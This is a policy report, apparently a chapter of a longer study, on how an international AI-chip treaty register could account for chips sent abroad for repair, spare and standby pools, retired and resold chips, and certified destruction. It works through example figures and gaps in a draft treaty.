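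Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company is, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). An owner therefore has to find out who controls a repair depot as well as where it is. The November rule adds a license requirement for chips going to data centers that supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, or about 760 H100s, and a replacement chip could trigger that requirement.

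The rules can also change while a chip is away. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the United Arab Emirates into a favored country group in July and moved Malaysia in the opposite direction in November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already en route in November. A chip being repaired abroad would probably not count as en route.

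### What records these trips leave

An exporter using either exception generally files an electronic export notice with the exception's code and the item's class, and must keep its own records. Neither exception requires the exporter to list AI chips' serial numbers.

For military items and certain security scanners, RPL also requires the exporter to record what it repaired or replaced, where the item was, and who received it, and to keep proof that the old one was destroyed or returned. The rules for firearms are even closer to what a chip register needs. When a gun enters the United States temporarily for servicing, customs officers receive a list with its model and serial number, and the exporter must show them the same list when the gun leaves. A treaty could apply this procedure to chips with almost no changes.

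Ordinary customs procedures exist mainly to settle what duty is owed. An importer can bring goods into the United States for repair without paying duty if it posts a bond and exports them within a year, a deadline that customs can extend. American goods that come home for repair have their own tariff code, while goods repaired abroad may owe duty on the value added by the repair, according to AVM Magazine, an aviation trade publication. Under the European Union's "standard exchange" procedure, an equivalent replacement can arrive first if the faulty item leaves within two months. An inspector can compare the dates, values and company names in these customs entries with a register, but the entries may not identify the individual chip.

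The training firm Learn Export Compliance guesses in *Temporary Import Exasperation* that one in three attempts to use a US temporary-import exemption fail because the import papers lack the required statement. This usually happens because nobody told the American company that the equipment was coming until it reached the loading dock.

### Which state should declare the chip

An agreement could require the owner's state to declare the chip throughout the repair, or require whichever state has physical custody to declare it. It could also require both states to list the chip but only the owner's state to count it. The table compares the three rules on four outcomes.

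| Outcome | Owner's state declares | State with custody declares | Both list it, home state counts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired and returned | Total correct, but inspectors at the depot find a chip missing from the local list | Correct at each end, but on no list in transit | Correct throughout |
| Exchanged for a different serial number | Depends on when ownership passes | Correct once both chips arrive | Correct once the depot confirms it is keeping the old chip |
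| Scrapped abroad | Home state must prove something it did not see | Repair state can prove it | Repair state proves it and home state removes the entry |
| Never comes back | Stays on the home list, but the depot's state has no duty to explain | Home state has no reason to look for it | Shows as overdue, with a record of where it was last |

Ownership is a poor guide to where chips are. A bank in a third country may own chips that an operator leases. If states had to declare the chips their companies own, the United States would have to declare any stock Nvidia owns in a depot in Taiwan, and inspectors in Taiwan would find chips that are on another state's list.

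If each state declares the chips in its custody, inspectors can see who could use a chip today, which is what they most want to know. But a chip can spend days with carriers, and the two states may report its movement on different dates. The home state also deducts the chip when it leaves, so the operator has little reason to complain if it never returns.

Matched entries avoid both problems but require more paperwork. The home state keeps the chip in its total, marked "in repair", while the repair state lists it as held for another state and leaves it out of its own total. The depot would need two event codes beyond the fourteen proposed earlier: "HI" when a held chip comes in and "HO" when it goes out. Neither code changes a total. Each round trip takes four entries, two of them from the depot, so 5,000 trips a year would take 20,000 entries. The inspectorate can match the entries with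 software, and neither state needs to see the other's register.

### A time limit, a ceiling and confirmation

The home state should be able to list a chip as temporarily away only for a limited time, and 90 days from the day the chip leaves the site is a reasonable limit. That is three times the 30-day repair assumed for the example site, and it matches the draft treaty's interval between register updates. The one-year limit in US law is too long for this purpose, since the example site removes 5,000 chips in a year. Counting from the day the chip arrives at the depot would also be a mistake, because a chip lost on the way would never become overdue.

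On day 90, the absence should become a permanent transfer if the repair state confirms that it has the chip and adds the chip to its total. The home state would subtract the chip from its own total on the same date. A warning on day 76 could serve as the 14 days' notice that the draft requires for transfers. If the depot is waiting for a part, the inspectorate could grant one extension, to day 180. Shortages happen, as they did with Titan's GPUs. If nobody can produce the chip, it should stay on the home state's account as missing, like any other lost chip.

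The inspectorate should also cap the number of chips abroad at once. The example site has 315 away in an ordinary quarter, so a cap of 400 would allow the average trip to lengthen from 23 days to 29. If trips took longer, faulty chips would wait in storage at the site until others came back. The cap would limit the possible damage but not make it small. If all 400 chips actually worked, they could perform the 10^24 operations of a banned training run in about a month, on the treaty drafters' assumptions.

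As in a domestic exchange, the depot should read each chip's serial number and confirm its arrival by the next working day. It should also agree to the shipment before it leaves. If ten days pass without confirmation, the inspectorate should ask the carrier and both states where the chip is.

### Fifty chips sent abroad

Suppose the example site sends 50 faulty H100s to a foreign depot on March 1. The depot has 200 H100s of its own, and no other chips move. The depot repairs and returns 30, exchanges 14 for chips from its stock, and finds four beyond repair. The owner's warranty has expired, so the depot doesn't replace those four.

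| Date | Event | Home total | Away or missing | Repair state's total | Held for home state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | 50 chips leave | 100,000 | 50 | 200 | 0 |
| March 6 | Depot confirms 49 | 100,000 | 50 | 200 | 49 |
| April 5 | 30 repaired chips are back | 100,000 | 20 | 200 | 19 |
| April 12 | 14 exchanges are complete | 100,000 | 6 | 200 | 5 |
| May 10 | Inspectorate certifies that 4 were destroyed | 99,996 | 2 | 200 | 1 |
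| May 30 | 90-day limit expires | 99,996 | 2 | 200 | 1 |

The depot's confirmation shows within days that one chip was not scanned. By March 11 that chip has been in transit for ten days, and when the carrier can't find it, the operator reports it missing. The other overdue chip is at the depot waiting for a part, so the inspectorate extends that chip's time limit to August 28. If it is still there on that date, it moves to the repair state's account, leaving 99,995 chips on the home account and 201 on the repair state's.

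On May 30 the two totals correctly add up to 100,196, which is the 100,200 chips at the start less the four destroyed. Under a custody rule, the home state would declare 99,994 and the repair state 201, and the combined total would be one too low because neither would count the missing chip. On March 3, that rule would have left out all 50 chips in the shipment because they were in transit. If the repair state had added the 49 arrivals to its total on March 6 while the home state still counted them, the combined total would have been 49 too high.

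### Repair outside the agreement

Matched entries depend on the state where the chip is repaired also reporting and admitting inspectors. A state outside the agreement has no duty to do either. A depot there could repair a chip, declare it scrap and then use it, and the home state could not prove the declaration false.

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states, which would make such cases uncommon. Taiwan could still be a difficult case because it makes the H100's processor and China would probably object to its joining as a state. Under nuclear safeguards, the IAEA inspects sites in Taiwan even though Taiwan is not a member. A similar arrangement could let chip inspectors into repair depots there without settling Taiwan's status.

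Where no such arrangement exists, the home state should keep the chip on its account, marked "unverified", until the chip returns or the inspectorate closes the case. A certificate of destruction from the depot would not be enough to remove it. All members together should have no more than 16 H100-equivalents away for repair in any one outside country. If the limit applied to each member separately, 20 members could have 320 H100-equivalents in the same country.

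If each trip takes 23 days, a limit of 16 chips at a time allows about 250 repairs a year, or 5% of what the example site alone needs. Large operators would therefore have to use depots in member states, or destroy faulty chips at home under supervision and buy new ones. At 2025 prices, replacing 5,000 H100s a year would cost around $155 million. That is expensive for a repair rule, but the rule would also give vendors a strong reason to put their depots where inspectors can visit.

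An owner outside the agreement may also send a faulty chip to a member's depot for repair. Returning it repaired would add a working chip where nobody can monitor it, which the draft treaty's export controls are meant to prevent. US law allows a repaired item to be returned if the original export was lawful and the repair did not improve it. A treaty should be stricter and treat the return as a new export, which the inspectorate could refuse.

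## Counting spare and standby chips

Repairing a chip can take weeks, so large sites keep spares to fill the empty slots. These spares are easily left off a register because many are switched off or stored outside the server rooms.

### Kinds of spare

A warm standby is a powered, installed machine held ready to replace one that fails. Operators keep these machines idle because the whole job would otherwise stall during the search for a replacement. At Meta, that search could take up to five minutes if the software released all of a job's GPUs and requested a new set. Salpekar and colleagues found that reserving a few standbys removed most of the delay. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes standbys that run self-tests, load the job's software and then sleep at low power until the system wakes them.

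An operator can also take machines from less urgent work. These spares do useful work between failures, but the large job has to wait while the software clears the other work off them.

A cold spare is a working chip or machine kept unpowered in storage. Nvidia's *Enterprise Support Services* page describes an on-site spares program in which DGX customers buy spares from distributors or authorized partners and manage the stock themselves. DGX H100 customers would probably have to buy whole servers as spares, and Nvidia might not know when they put one to use.

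Other stock near the site, such as the replacement parts in Nvidia's service centers, belongs to someone else. Sellers also hold complete servers, and unsold Nvidia servers were piling up in late 2026, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. Some operators own new chips that they cannot yet install because they lack power or space.

A declaration that covered only "operational" or only "installed" chips would treat these groups differently.

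| Kind of spare | Would "operational" omit it? | Would "installed" omit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Warm standby | Possibly, if it is idle or asleep | No |
| Spare pool running other jobs | No | No |
| Cold spare on site | Yes | Yes, unless it is in a rack |
| Vendor or seller stock nearby | Yes | Yes |
| New chips waiting for power or space | Yes | Yes, unless they are already in racks |

Requiring operators to declare "operational" chips is worse than requiring them to declare "installed" ones, because an operator could switch off 1,000 H100s the evening before filing and truthfully leave them out. Counting installed chips prevents this but still misses spares in storage. If the declaration covered only chips used for AI training, an operator could also leave out a pool of spares that was running something else that week.

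Remote checks don't make up for these omissions. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a data center's actual power draw with the draw expected from its declared chips. This could reveal extra chips that are running, but it would miss cold spares, which draw no power. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that location checks based on signal delay work only once a chip is installed and networked. These checks therefore can't find chips in a warehouse either.

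### Chips waiting for power

Uninstalled chips used to be a minor category, but some of the largest buyers now hold many of them. In late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that the company had chips in inventory that it could not plug in. TechRadar quotes him as blaming a shortage of power and of finished buildings near it, not of chips. Fortune (2025) reports that the wait for electricity is typically about three years in most of the United States. Operators order chips long after they apply for power, so the chips will not usually sit unused for that long, but a late connection can leave delivered chips uninstalled.

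Amazon's stock of uninstalled chips is the best documented. Internal emails seen by Business Insider show that its cloud division expected about $5 billion of Nvidia GB300 racks in August 2026 and roughly $3 billion more each month after that, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). Some of the racks went to intermediary warehouses because the data centers lacked the power to run them. SecurityDog's *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* (2026) reports that Amazon calls storing finished racks near its sites normal practice and denies that it lacks a workable plan for installing them.

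Neither report gives a number of chips. If a rack of 72 GPUs cost $4 million, $3 billion would buy 750 racks a month, or 54,000 GPUs. Even if only a tenth of those went into storage, a declaration of installed chips would omit 5,400 GPUs in the first month.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cover spare and standby chips, because it counts any set of AI chips in one place, whether or not they are running. Scher and colleagues give a 72-GPU Nvidia rack as an example of a covered cluster, so a warehouse with a single such rack would have to be declared and open to inspectors.

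As with chips under repair, one company may own spare chips while another holds them. Amazon used to take ownership of racks when they reached the data center, but it now does so earlier in the supply chain, and another company may be running the warehouse. The simplest arrangement is to give each warehouse its own account and report the move to the data center as a transfer between declared sites. The treaty's 14 days' notice should cause little trouble, because operators plan rack installations in advance.

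The register also needs a separate condition for these chips, such as "awaiting installation", and should record the intended building and the date it is expected to have power. If the operator listed them as ordinary spares, they would far outnumber the few hundred chips it keeps for repairs. An operator could also use this label for an unexplained stockpile, so the inspectorate should ask for evidence of the building and its power connection, and ask again if the chips are still waiting after that date.

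### How operators size their pools

*AIReSim*, a simulator built by researchers at the University of British Columbia and Meta, shows how the different pools work together. Users enter the job size, number of standbys, pool sizes, failure rates and repair times. In the paper's example, a job runs on 4,096 servers and has 32 warm standbys. These are all part of a working pool of 4,200 servers, and there is also a spare pool of 500. Automated repair takes 30 minutes and manual repair takes three days. These values are illustrative and don't describe Meta's clusters.

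When a server fails, a standby takes its place and the job restarts from its last saved state. The failed server goes to automated repair, then to a technician if automated repair doesn't work. If it comes back soon enough, it rejoins the same job. Once the standbys run out, the scheduler chooses servers again from the working pool. If that pool is also empty, the scheduler interrupts other jobs in the spare pool. If the spare pool has no servers left, the job stops until a repair finishes.

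Some servers keep failing even after repair. An operator can count each server's failures over a set period and retire any that exceed a limit, which permanently reduces the pool. Retirement applies to the whole server, even though seven of its eight GPUs may still work and the test that led to its retirement may have been wrong. All eight chips must therefore stay on the register.

In the main experiments, the researchers used 16 standbys, a spare pool of 200, and repair times of two hours and two days. They found no need for a working pool larger than 4,160 servers, which is 64 more than the job requires, though the paper puts the margin at 32. A rough calculation shows why so few extra servers are enough. The default failure rates produce about 72 failures a day at first, and if one failed server in five needs manual repair, the average repair takes about half a day. By Little's law, around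 35 servers are then out for repair at any time.

ByteDance uses a formula instead of a simulation. Wan and colleagues treat each machine's failure as an independent event, calculate how many machines are likely to fail together, and keep enough standbys for 99% of cases. That gives two standbys for jobs on 128 or 256 machines, three for 512 and four for 1,024. These counts fit a failure rate of about 0.12% per machine per day. Such a small pool is enough because the system starts preparing new standbys as soon as it uses the old ones.

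Both methods count servers and assume quick replacement or repair. A chip sent back to a factory can be away for a month, so the stock of spare chips has to be much larger in proportion.

### Testing whether failures explain a pool

An inspectorate can apply ByteDance's reasoning to chips. The calculation needs two figures from the register, the number of removals per day and the number of days that each slot would stay empty without a spare:

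m = removals per day × days empty

spares needed = m + 2.33 × √m

Here m is the average number of empty slots. If chips fail independently, the standard deviation is √m, and the number of empty slots is at most 2.33 standard deviations above the average 99% of the time. At the example site, with 13.7 removals a day and a 30-day repair, m is 411 and the standard deviation is about 20, so the site needs about 458 spares. It held 150 at the end of the example quarter, which is well below that number, so there is no reason to question them.

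A pool of 2,000 H100s does. Even an operator that wanted a margin of five standard deviations would stop at about 510.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate of 0.45% a year for 1,056 A100s and H100s at a US supercomputing center, a tenth of the rate assumed for the example site.

| Removal rate | Days each slot would be empty | Average empty slots | Spares needed |
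|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | 30 | 37 | 51 |
| 5%, with advance replacement | 3 | 41 | 56 |
| 5% | 30 | 411 | 458 |
| 5% | 60 | 822 | 889 |
| 23.4% (Titan's worst period) | 30 | 1,930 | 2,030 |

Failures could explain a pool of 2,000 chips only if the site lost chips about as fast as Titan did at its worst, or waited about 140 days for each repair. Either would show up in the inventory-change reports. Boxed spare chips don't help when servers are only draining or rebooting, so an operator couldn't justify the pool just by citing the 5–20% of extra capacity that Cui and colleagues projected from Delta.

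The test assumes that failures are independent, which is often untrue. If a vendor always exchanged whole eight-chip baseboards, chips would leave in groups of eight. If the total number of removals stayed the same, so would the average, but the standard deviation would rise to 57 and the site would need about 545 spares.

A bad batch does more damage because it raises the average failure rate. Suppose 10,000 of the site's chips share a defect and half of them fail within a year. Removals rise from 13.7 to 26 a day, and about 780 slots are empty at once. An operator that had stocked 458 spares would be more than 300 short. Such defects are not rare. Titan had a resistor defect, and Salpekar and colleagues trace a growing number of drive failures at Meta to a single firmware bug. One failed network switch at ByteDance can also take 32 machines offline, eight times the number of standbys for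 its largest test job, though the chips are unharmed.

A large pool can therefore have a legitimate reason. For example, buying thousands of extra GPUs for Titan before Nvidia stopped making them would have been wise in hindsight. If a pool fails the test, the inspectorate should ask for a reason, such as the vendor's diagnosis of a bad batch or notice that a model is going out of production, rather than treat the failure as a violation.

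### Three possible rules

Under a possession rule, whoever holds a chip declares it, whatever its condition. The draft treaty already works this way, treating surplus chips as working ones. The rule avoids disputes over whether an idle standby chip is "operational", and moving a chip from a shelf to a server leaves the total unchanged. Vendors and sellers would declare their own stock. For chips that change hands often, Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of a random sample from manufacture to destruction. But even if the list is complete, a holder could still use a spare between inspections.

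Keeping cold spares in sealed crates, as suggested earlier, would help with that. Inspectors should test the hardware before sealing it, because an unpowered server is easy to fake. Avellar and Grunewald describe a case in which US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly set out non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers for an inspection.

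Each time staff broke a seal, they would log the time, the seal's number, and the serial number and destination of every chip they took out. The example site uses about 96 spares a week, so sealing each one separately would be a lot of work. It could instead keep 122 loose, enough for nearly any week, and seal the other 336 in seven crates of 48. Staff would then open about two crates a week. Inspectors could also watch the storage area remotely. Nuclear inspectors use cameras in tamper-indicating housings, and one of their systems adds laser scanners that detect movement across a virtual boundary.

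Seals suit racks waiting for power even better, because nobody needs to open them for months. Warm standbys have to be ready within minutes, so seals don't suit them, but inspectors can wake them and request a signed reply.

A third rule would cap spares at a fixed share of installed chips. This is easy to state and check, but small sites need proportionately more spares. A cap of 0.5% would allow the example site 500, slightly more than it needs. A site with 1,000 H100s and the same failure rate would be allowed five but need about nine. A cap would also give operators a reason to put spares into servers so that they count as installed. And a state with two million installed H100s could still hold 10,000 spares.

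The possession rule should come first, because the other two can't work without a full list. Seals are worth adding for any chip likely to stay in storage for more than a few weeks. The inspectorate could use the formula above, rather than a fixed cap, to decide when to ask questions.

### Objections from operators

Operators would object to waiting for an inspector to open a sealed crate, since a server with a dead GPU earns nothing and the delay could cost more than the repair. But the seal only has to show that somebody opened the crate, so staff could break it whenever they needed a chip and report it by the next working day. The loose spares would cover urgent repairs, and on a large training job a warm standby would already have taken over. Inspections that remove chips are more disruptive. For those, Avellar and Grunewald propose that the US government keep a reserve of chips to lend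 to owners while it examines theirs, and an inspectorate could do the same.

The other objection, that declarations would disclose sensitive information, is harder to answer. The number of spares is a clue to how often an operator's chips fail, and the number awaiting installation shows how many more chips it has bought than it can power. Competitors and investors would like to know both. The public learned of Amazon's warehouses only because somebody leaked internal emails.

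Reporting this kind of information to a government has some precedent. The United States pre-approves certain foreign data centers to receive controlled chips, and these centers must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. A treaty register would be riskier because it would give similar information to an international body that includes rival states. Operators could keep the serial numbers and crate logs on site, as in the hybrid arrangement, but the inspectorate would still need the number of chips in each condition to tell whether an operator had 458 spares or 2,000.

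## Recording retirement, destruction and resale

Operators retire most AI chips while they still work. At the example site, faults would remove under a quarter of the original H100s in five years. The operator would replace the rest because newer chips could earn more from the same building and power supply.

A data center can earn more from the same power by replacing older chips with newer ones. On September 7, 2026, an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour and a B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, for $6.75 (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). An H100 draws up to 700 watts and a B200 about 1,000, so one megawatt can power about 1,430 H100s, earning $4,690 an hour, or 1,000 B200s, earning $6,750. If customers rented every chip all the time, switching that megawatt to B200s would bring in an extra $18 million a year.

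Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) price a B200 at $75,000, including its share of the server, and a second-hand H100 at $18,500. At those prices, 1,000 B200s would cost $75 million, and selling the H100s they replace would recover about $26 million. The switch would pay for itself in about 2.7 years, or 4.2 years if the operator had to destroy the H100s. These sums exclude electricity, installation and changes in rent, but they show that the resale price affects when an operator retires a chip.

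Shortages can keep old chips in use longer. MPAK's *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin* (2026) reported that the price of renting an H100 had risen 22% in a month because companies could not get enough newer chips, and that B200s were selling for more than at their launch a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave has signed contracts into 2029 for A100s, which date from 2020. An inspectorate therefore can't tell from a chip's age whether its owner has retired it.

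### Where retired chips go

An operator can move an old chip to lighter work, sell it, recover its parts or send it for shredding.

| Route | What happens | Entries in the register |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter work in the same company | The chip runs smaller jobs, sometimes at another site | None if it stays, TO and TI if it moves |
| Sale | A broker or marketplace finds a new owner | SO for the seller, BU for the buyer |
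| Parts recovery | Staff remove parts that still work | The chip's entry stays open until certified destruction |
| Shredding | A recycler breaks up the chip and recovers the metal | DE, once the inspectorate certifies destruction |

Large operators try to reuse old hardware first. Google took more than 7.5 million components from decommissioned hardware in 2025 for its own building, upgrade and spares programs. It considers selling components only when it doesn't need them, and has resold more than 54 million since 2015, according to Daoud (2026). Microsoft sends old equipment to its Circular Centers, which sort and test it for internal reuse, resale or donation to training academies. It reused more than 3.2 million components in 2024, according to Data Centre Magazine (2026).

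None of these figures counts AI chips separately from drives, memory and other parts. Microsoft also reports that it "reused or recycled" 90.9% of its servers and components in its 2024 financial year, a figure that combines working servers with shredded ones. ESG Post's *Microsoft's total emissions climb 25 per cent* gives the rate as 92% for the second year running. A gap of about one percentage point hardly matters in an environmental report, but at the example site it would amount to about 1,000 chips.

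The draft treaty would require the inspectorate's permission to recover parts, though the inspectorate could give general permission for heat sinks and other parts that do no computing. The rule does not appear to cover drives and ordinary memory from the rest of the server.

### The used-chip market

In July 2026, Compute Exchange, which helps customers find computing capacity, opened a marketplace for used and refurbished GPUs, mainly H100s and A100s. Buyers describe what they want, and the company matches them with suppliers and helps with shipping. The company says requests have ranged from hundreds of GPUs to tens of thousands, though these are not figures for completed sales (SiliconANGLE, *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs*, 2026). Another marketplace, described in Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware*, advertises trades with "verified counterparties".

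Sellers also use ordinary shopping sites. In October 2026, the IT company Core 4 Solutions listed 300 racks containing 9,600 A100s on eBay for $59.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. Each rack has four servers, each with eight 40 GB GPUs, according to ServerNews' *На eBay выставили б/у суперкомпьютер за $60 миллионов* (2026), which values the GPUs alone at roughly $24 million.

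At half their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 9,600 A100s could perform the 10^24 operations of a banned training run in about eight days. High prices in China also tempt sellers to export old chips. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that five-year-old A100 servers there had tripled in price by June, to as much as $82,000.

### A cluster built from old chips

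Much older chips are also useful. Cao and colleagues built a cluster from 128 V100s, which are two generations older than the H100, buying the chips, servers and network cards second-hand. The cluster cost about $32,000 in 2024. By March 2026 the same parts cost $22,000, and a V100 that sold for $10,000 when new cost about $60 in bulk.

The cluster had 58 incidents in a year, of which 50 needed only a reset. The other eight were hardware failures in five ordinary processors, two network cards and one GPU. The paper divides all eight by the 128 GPUs to get an annual failure rate of 6.25%, but only one GPU failed, a rate of 0.8%. Because that rate is based on a single failure, the true rate could be as high as about 4%. The researchers had also stress-tested the GPUs beforehand and rejected unsuitable ones, so a buyer who skipped this step should expect more failures.

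The cluster ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama language model at about 224,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second on requests with long inputs, 3.6 times as many as a single B200. The 70-billion-parameter version does not fit in one V100's 16 GB of memory, so the researchers spread its layers over many GPUs. The whole cluster reached 1,512 tokens a second with this version, compared with about 37,000 for a server with eight B200s.

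Cao and colleagues consider the cluster poorly suited to training because the links between its GPUs are slow and one failure can undo a lot of work. But OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on V100s, so the main obstacles are cost and time. At half their peak speed, 128 V100s would take about four years to perform 10^24 operations.

The draft treaty would still cover this cluster. Its combined speed is 16,000 TFLOP/s, just over the limit of 15,824, and its 2,048 GB of memory is well over the limit of 1,280 GB. The treaty's drafters expected the price of 16 H100s to prevent most accidental violations, but a buyer could exceed the memory limit with 81 V100s, which together cost less than $5,000, excluding servers, and are about as fast as ten H100s. The inspectorate would therefore have to deal with small laboratories and hobbyists who did not know that the treaty applied to them.

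### Splitting a large sale into small lots

The eBay listing shows how a large number of chips could leave the register without anyone hiding them. An A100 performs 312 TFLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and an H100 performs 989, so the 9,600 A100s are equal to about 3,030 H100s (9,600 × 312 ÷ 989). That is far over the limit, but a small lot would be under it, and the next table gives the largest lot of each model that stays within both limits.

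| Model | Most chips by speed | Most chips by memory | Largest lot | Lots needed for 9,600 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100, 16 GB | 126 | 80 | 80 | 120 |
| A100, 40 GB | 50 | 32 | 32 | 300 |
| A100, 80 GB | 50 | 16 | 16 | 600 |
| H100, 80 GB | 16 | 16 | 16 | 600 |

Each rack in the listing holds 32 of the 40 GB A100s. Core 4 could sell one unopened rack to each of 300 buyers, and none of them would have a covered cluster. The register lists only chips in covered clusters, so all 9,600 could disappear from it. A buyer who later collected 100 of the racks would have about 1,010 H100-equivalents, close to the size at which the drafters doubt that intelligence services could find a secret site.

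Several parts of the draft by Scher and colleagues bear on such a sale.

| Part of the draft | What it requires | How well it works against small lots |
|---|---|---|
| Article V, paragraph 2 | States make reasonable efforts to monitor sales and detect new clusters | Weakly, because small owners need not declare their chips |
| Article V, paragraph 3 | States do not split up chips to evade the rules | Well against a sham sale, but an ordinary sale may have no such purpose |
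| Article V, paragraph 4 | The technical body may require custody records for transfers | Well, if it requires them for every later sale too |
| Article V, paragraph 6 | Every planned transfer needs notice and approval | Well at the first sale, since no lot is too small |
| Article V, paragraph 7 | Surplus and decommissioned chips count as working until their certified destruction | Partly, because it does not say who declares them after a sale |
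| Article VI, paragraph 4 | The technical body authorizes and tracks every sale | Well on paper, though it presumes approval within the coalition |

The approval rule is the strongest because the inspectorate would see 300 requests from the same seller. But it would then have to keep a record of where every rack went, and the draft gives it no list of small owners to check. The notes to Article V direct monitoring at sales above one H100-equivalent, so a sale of three A100s would fall below even that threshold. The draft also contains a small error, because it defines a covered cluster as one above 16 H100-equivalents but applies the small-stock exemption only to stocks below 16, which leaves a rack of exactly 16 in neither category.

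Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip and every sale but decided against it, partly because they expect few loose chips to remain once states have cataloged their clusters. That may be true when the first register is complete, but it becomes less true as those clusters retire and their chips can be split up. The example site alone could be divided into 6,250 lots of 16 chips.

The simplest remedy is to keep a chip on the register once it has been listed, even if it passes to an owner with few other chips. A small owner would need only an account listing its chips, not a declared facility. This would still miss chips that had never belonged to a covered cluster, but under Article VI the technical body tracks new chips from the factory.

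### Matching the seller's entry with the buyer's

Under the event codes proposed earlier, a seller files an SO entry to remove a chip from its account. If that entry took effect when the chip left the seller's site, a seller could remove any chip by naming a fictitious buyer. The SO entry should therefore remain provisional until the buyer files a BU entry with the same serial number. The chip would then move from the seller's account to the buyer's on a single date.

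This is stricter than the rule for a company moving chips between its own declared sites, where a chip in transit appears in neither account. A seller that has already been paid has less reason to care whether the chip arrives than a company moving its own chips does.

Suppose a seller ships one rack of 32 A100s:

| Day | Event | Seller's account | Buyer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Seller gives notice with 32 serial numbers, and buyer confirms the order | 32 | 0 |
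| 14 | Inspectorate approves, and the rack leaves | 32, marked "sold, in transit" | 0 |
| 18 | Buyer scans 31 chips and files BU entries | 1 | 31 |
| 19 | Carrier can't find the last chip, and seller reports it missing | 1, marked "missing" | 31 |

Sellers would object to being responsible for chips they no longer own. They could protect themselves by withholding part of the delivery or the warranty until the buyer files its entry. A marketplace could hold the buyer's payment until both entries match. Since Compute Exchange already helps with shipping and completing the transaction, it could also file the reports for both sides.

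Matching does not stop a seller and buyer from cheating together. A shell company could confirm that it had received 32 chips, send them to a secret site and close down. The inspectorate should check who controls a new buyer and where it will keep the chips before approving its first purchase. After delivery, it could ask for signed replies from chips that support attestation, or send someone to inspect the rest. A marketplace's checks on its customers may help, but they are probably designed to confirm that a customer can pay or deliver.

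### Brokers, bankruptcies and small buyers

Some brokers only introduce a buyer to a seller, who ships the chips directly to the buyer. Such a broker needs no account, but both reports should name it so that inspectors can find its records. Other brokers keep stock, such as the three racks of 240 A100s in Core 4 Solutions' *240x a100 80gb liquid ocp cluster ref*. These chips have 19,200 GB of memory in total, 15 times the treaty limit, so the warehouse holding them would need its own declaration, even if they stayed for only a week.

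A broker could buy and sell those racks between two 90-day updates without appearing in a register. The next-working-day deadline would prevent this. It would also preserve each chip's history when a broker combines chips from several sellers in one lot or splits one seller's chips among several buyers.

The 14-day notice rule would apply twice to a chip that passed through a broker's warehouse, once when the broker bought it and once when the broker sold it. The inspectorate could give standing approval for purchases to brokers that agreed to regular inspections, and require notice only of their sales. These brokers could then buy quickly, and the inspectorate would still know who was buying each chip before it left the warehouse.

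Bankruptcy is harder to handle, because the people who kept the register may have lost their jobs by the time anyone asks about a chip. The draft has no special rule for it, but its duties fall on states, so the state would still have to account for the chips after the operator collapsed. National law should pass the operator's reporting duties to whoever the court puts in charge of its property. That person should notify the inspectorate by the next working day, and inspectors should count the chips and seal the storage rooms before an auction.

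A lender may take ownership of chips that the operator pledged as security for a loan. The register should record the new owner but leave the chips on the site's account until they move. Creditors would probably object to having to sell only to buyers with accounts, since fewer bidders usually mean a lower price. The inspectorate could approve bidders before the auction so that the winner does not have to wait another 14 days.

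Buyers below the limit are the most numerous and have the fewest staff to fill in forms, so each could confirm the serial numbers it holds once a year and report a sale or loss when it happens. They should have to agree to occasional visits as a condition of purchase, because the draft's routine inspections are for declared facilities. If 30 of the 300 rack buyers had passed their chips to someone else, visiting 22 buyers at random would give a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 30. Ten companies with one rack each may be one company with ten racks, so software should also add up the holdings of buyers that share an address, a bank account or a controlling owner.

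A small buyer could avoid most of this by keeping the chips in a larger data center. The notes to Article V suggest moving small groups of chips into one, where their owners could still use them over a network. A university could buy one of the eBay racks and pay a declared facility to run it, and the facility would then do the reporting.

### What counts as destruction

A chip is beyond repair only if nobody can make its processor work again. Cutting the connectors off an H100 module or drilling through its circuit board is not enough, because the processor could still work on another board. Disabling the chip through software is not enough either, because an inspector could not easily prove that the change was permanent.

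Destruction has to break up the package itself, including every computing die inside it. Partial damage isn't enough, because a processor can work with some of its circuits switched off. Nvidia sells the H100 in that state to allow for manufacturing defects. Shredding an H100 package also destroys its memory.

The draft's unwritten annex on destruction could set a maximum size for the pieces of a destroyed chip. An H100's die is about 815 square millimeters, so a shredder would have to break it into at least 33 pieces for each to fit inside a 5-millimeter square. With permission, staff could remove the heat sink first and recycle its metal separately.

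Recyclers already issue certificates of destruction, mainly to assure customers that nobody can recover the data on old drives. A treaty certificate would have to identify each chip and show that somebody independent had watched:

| What the certificate records | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Certificate number and the chip's register entry | Closing the right entry, and only once |
| Package identifier or markings, UUID and board serial number | Identifying the chip even if someone changed its board |
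| Result of a final test or signed reply | Showing that the chip was genuine and whether it worked |
| Date, place, method and size of the pieces | Checking that the method was an approved one |
| Names of the inspector and the operator's witness | Giving investigators someone to question |
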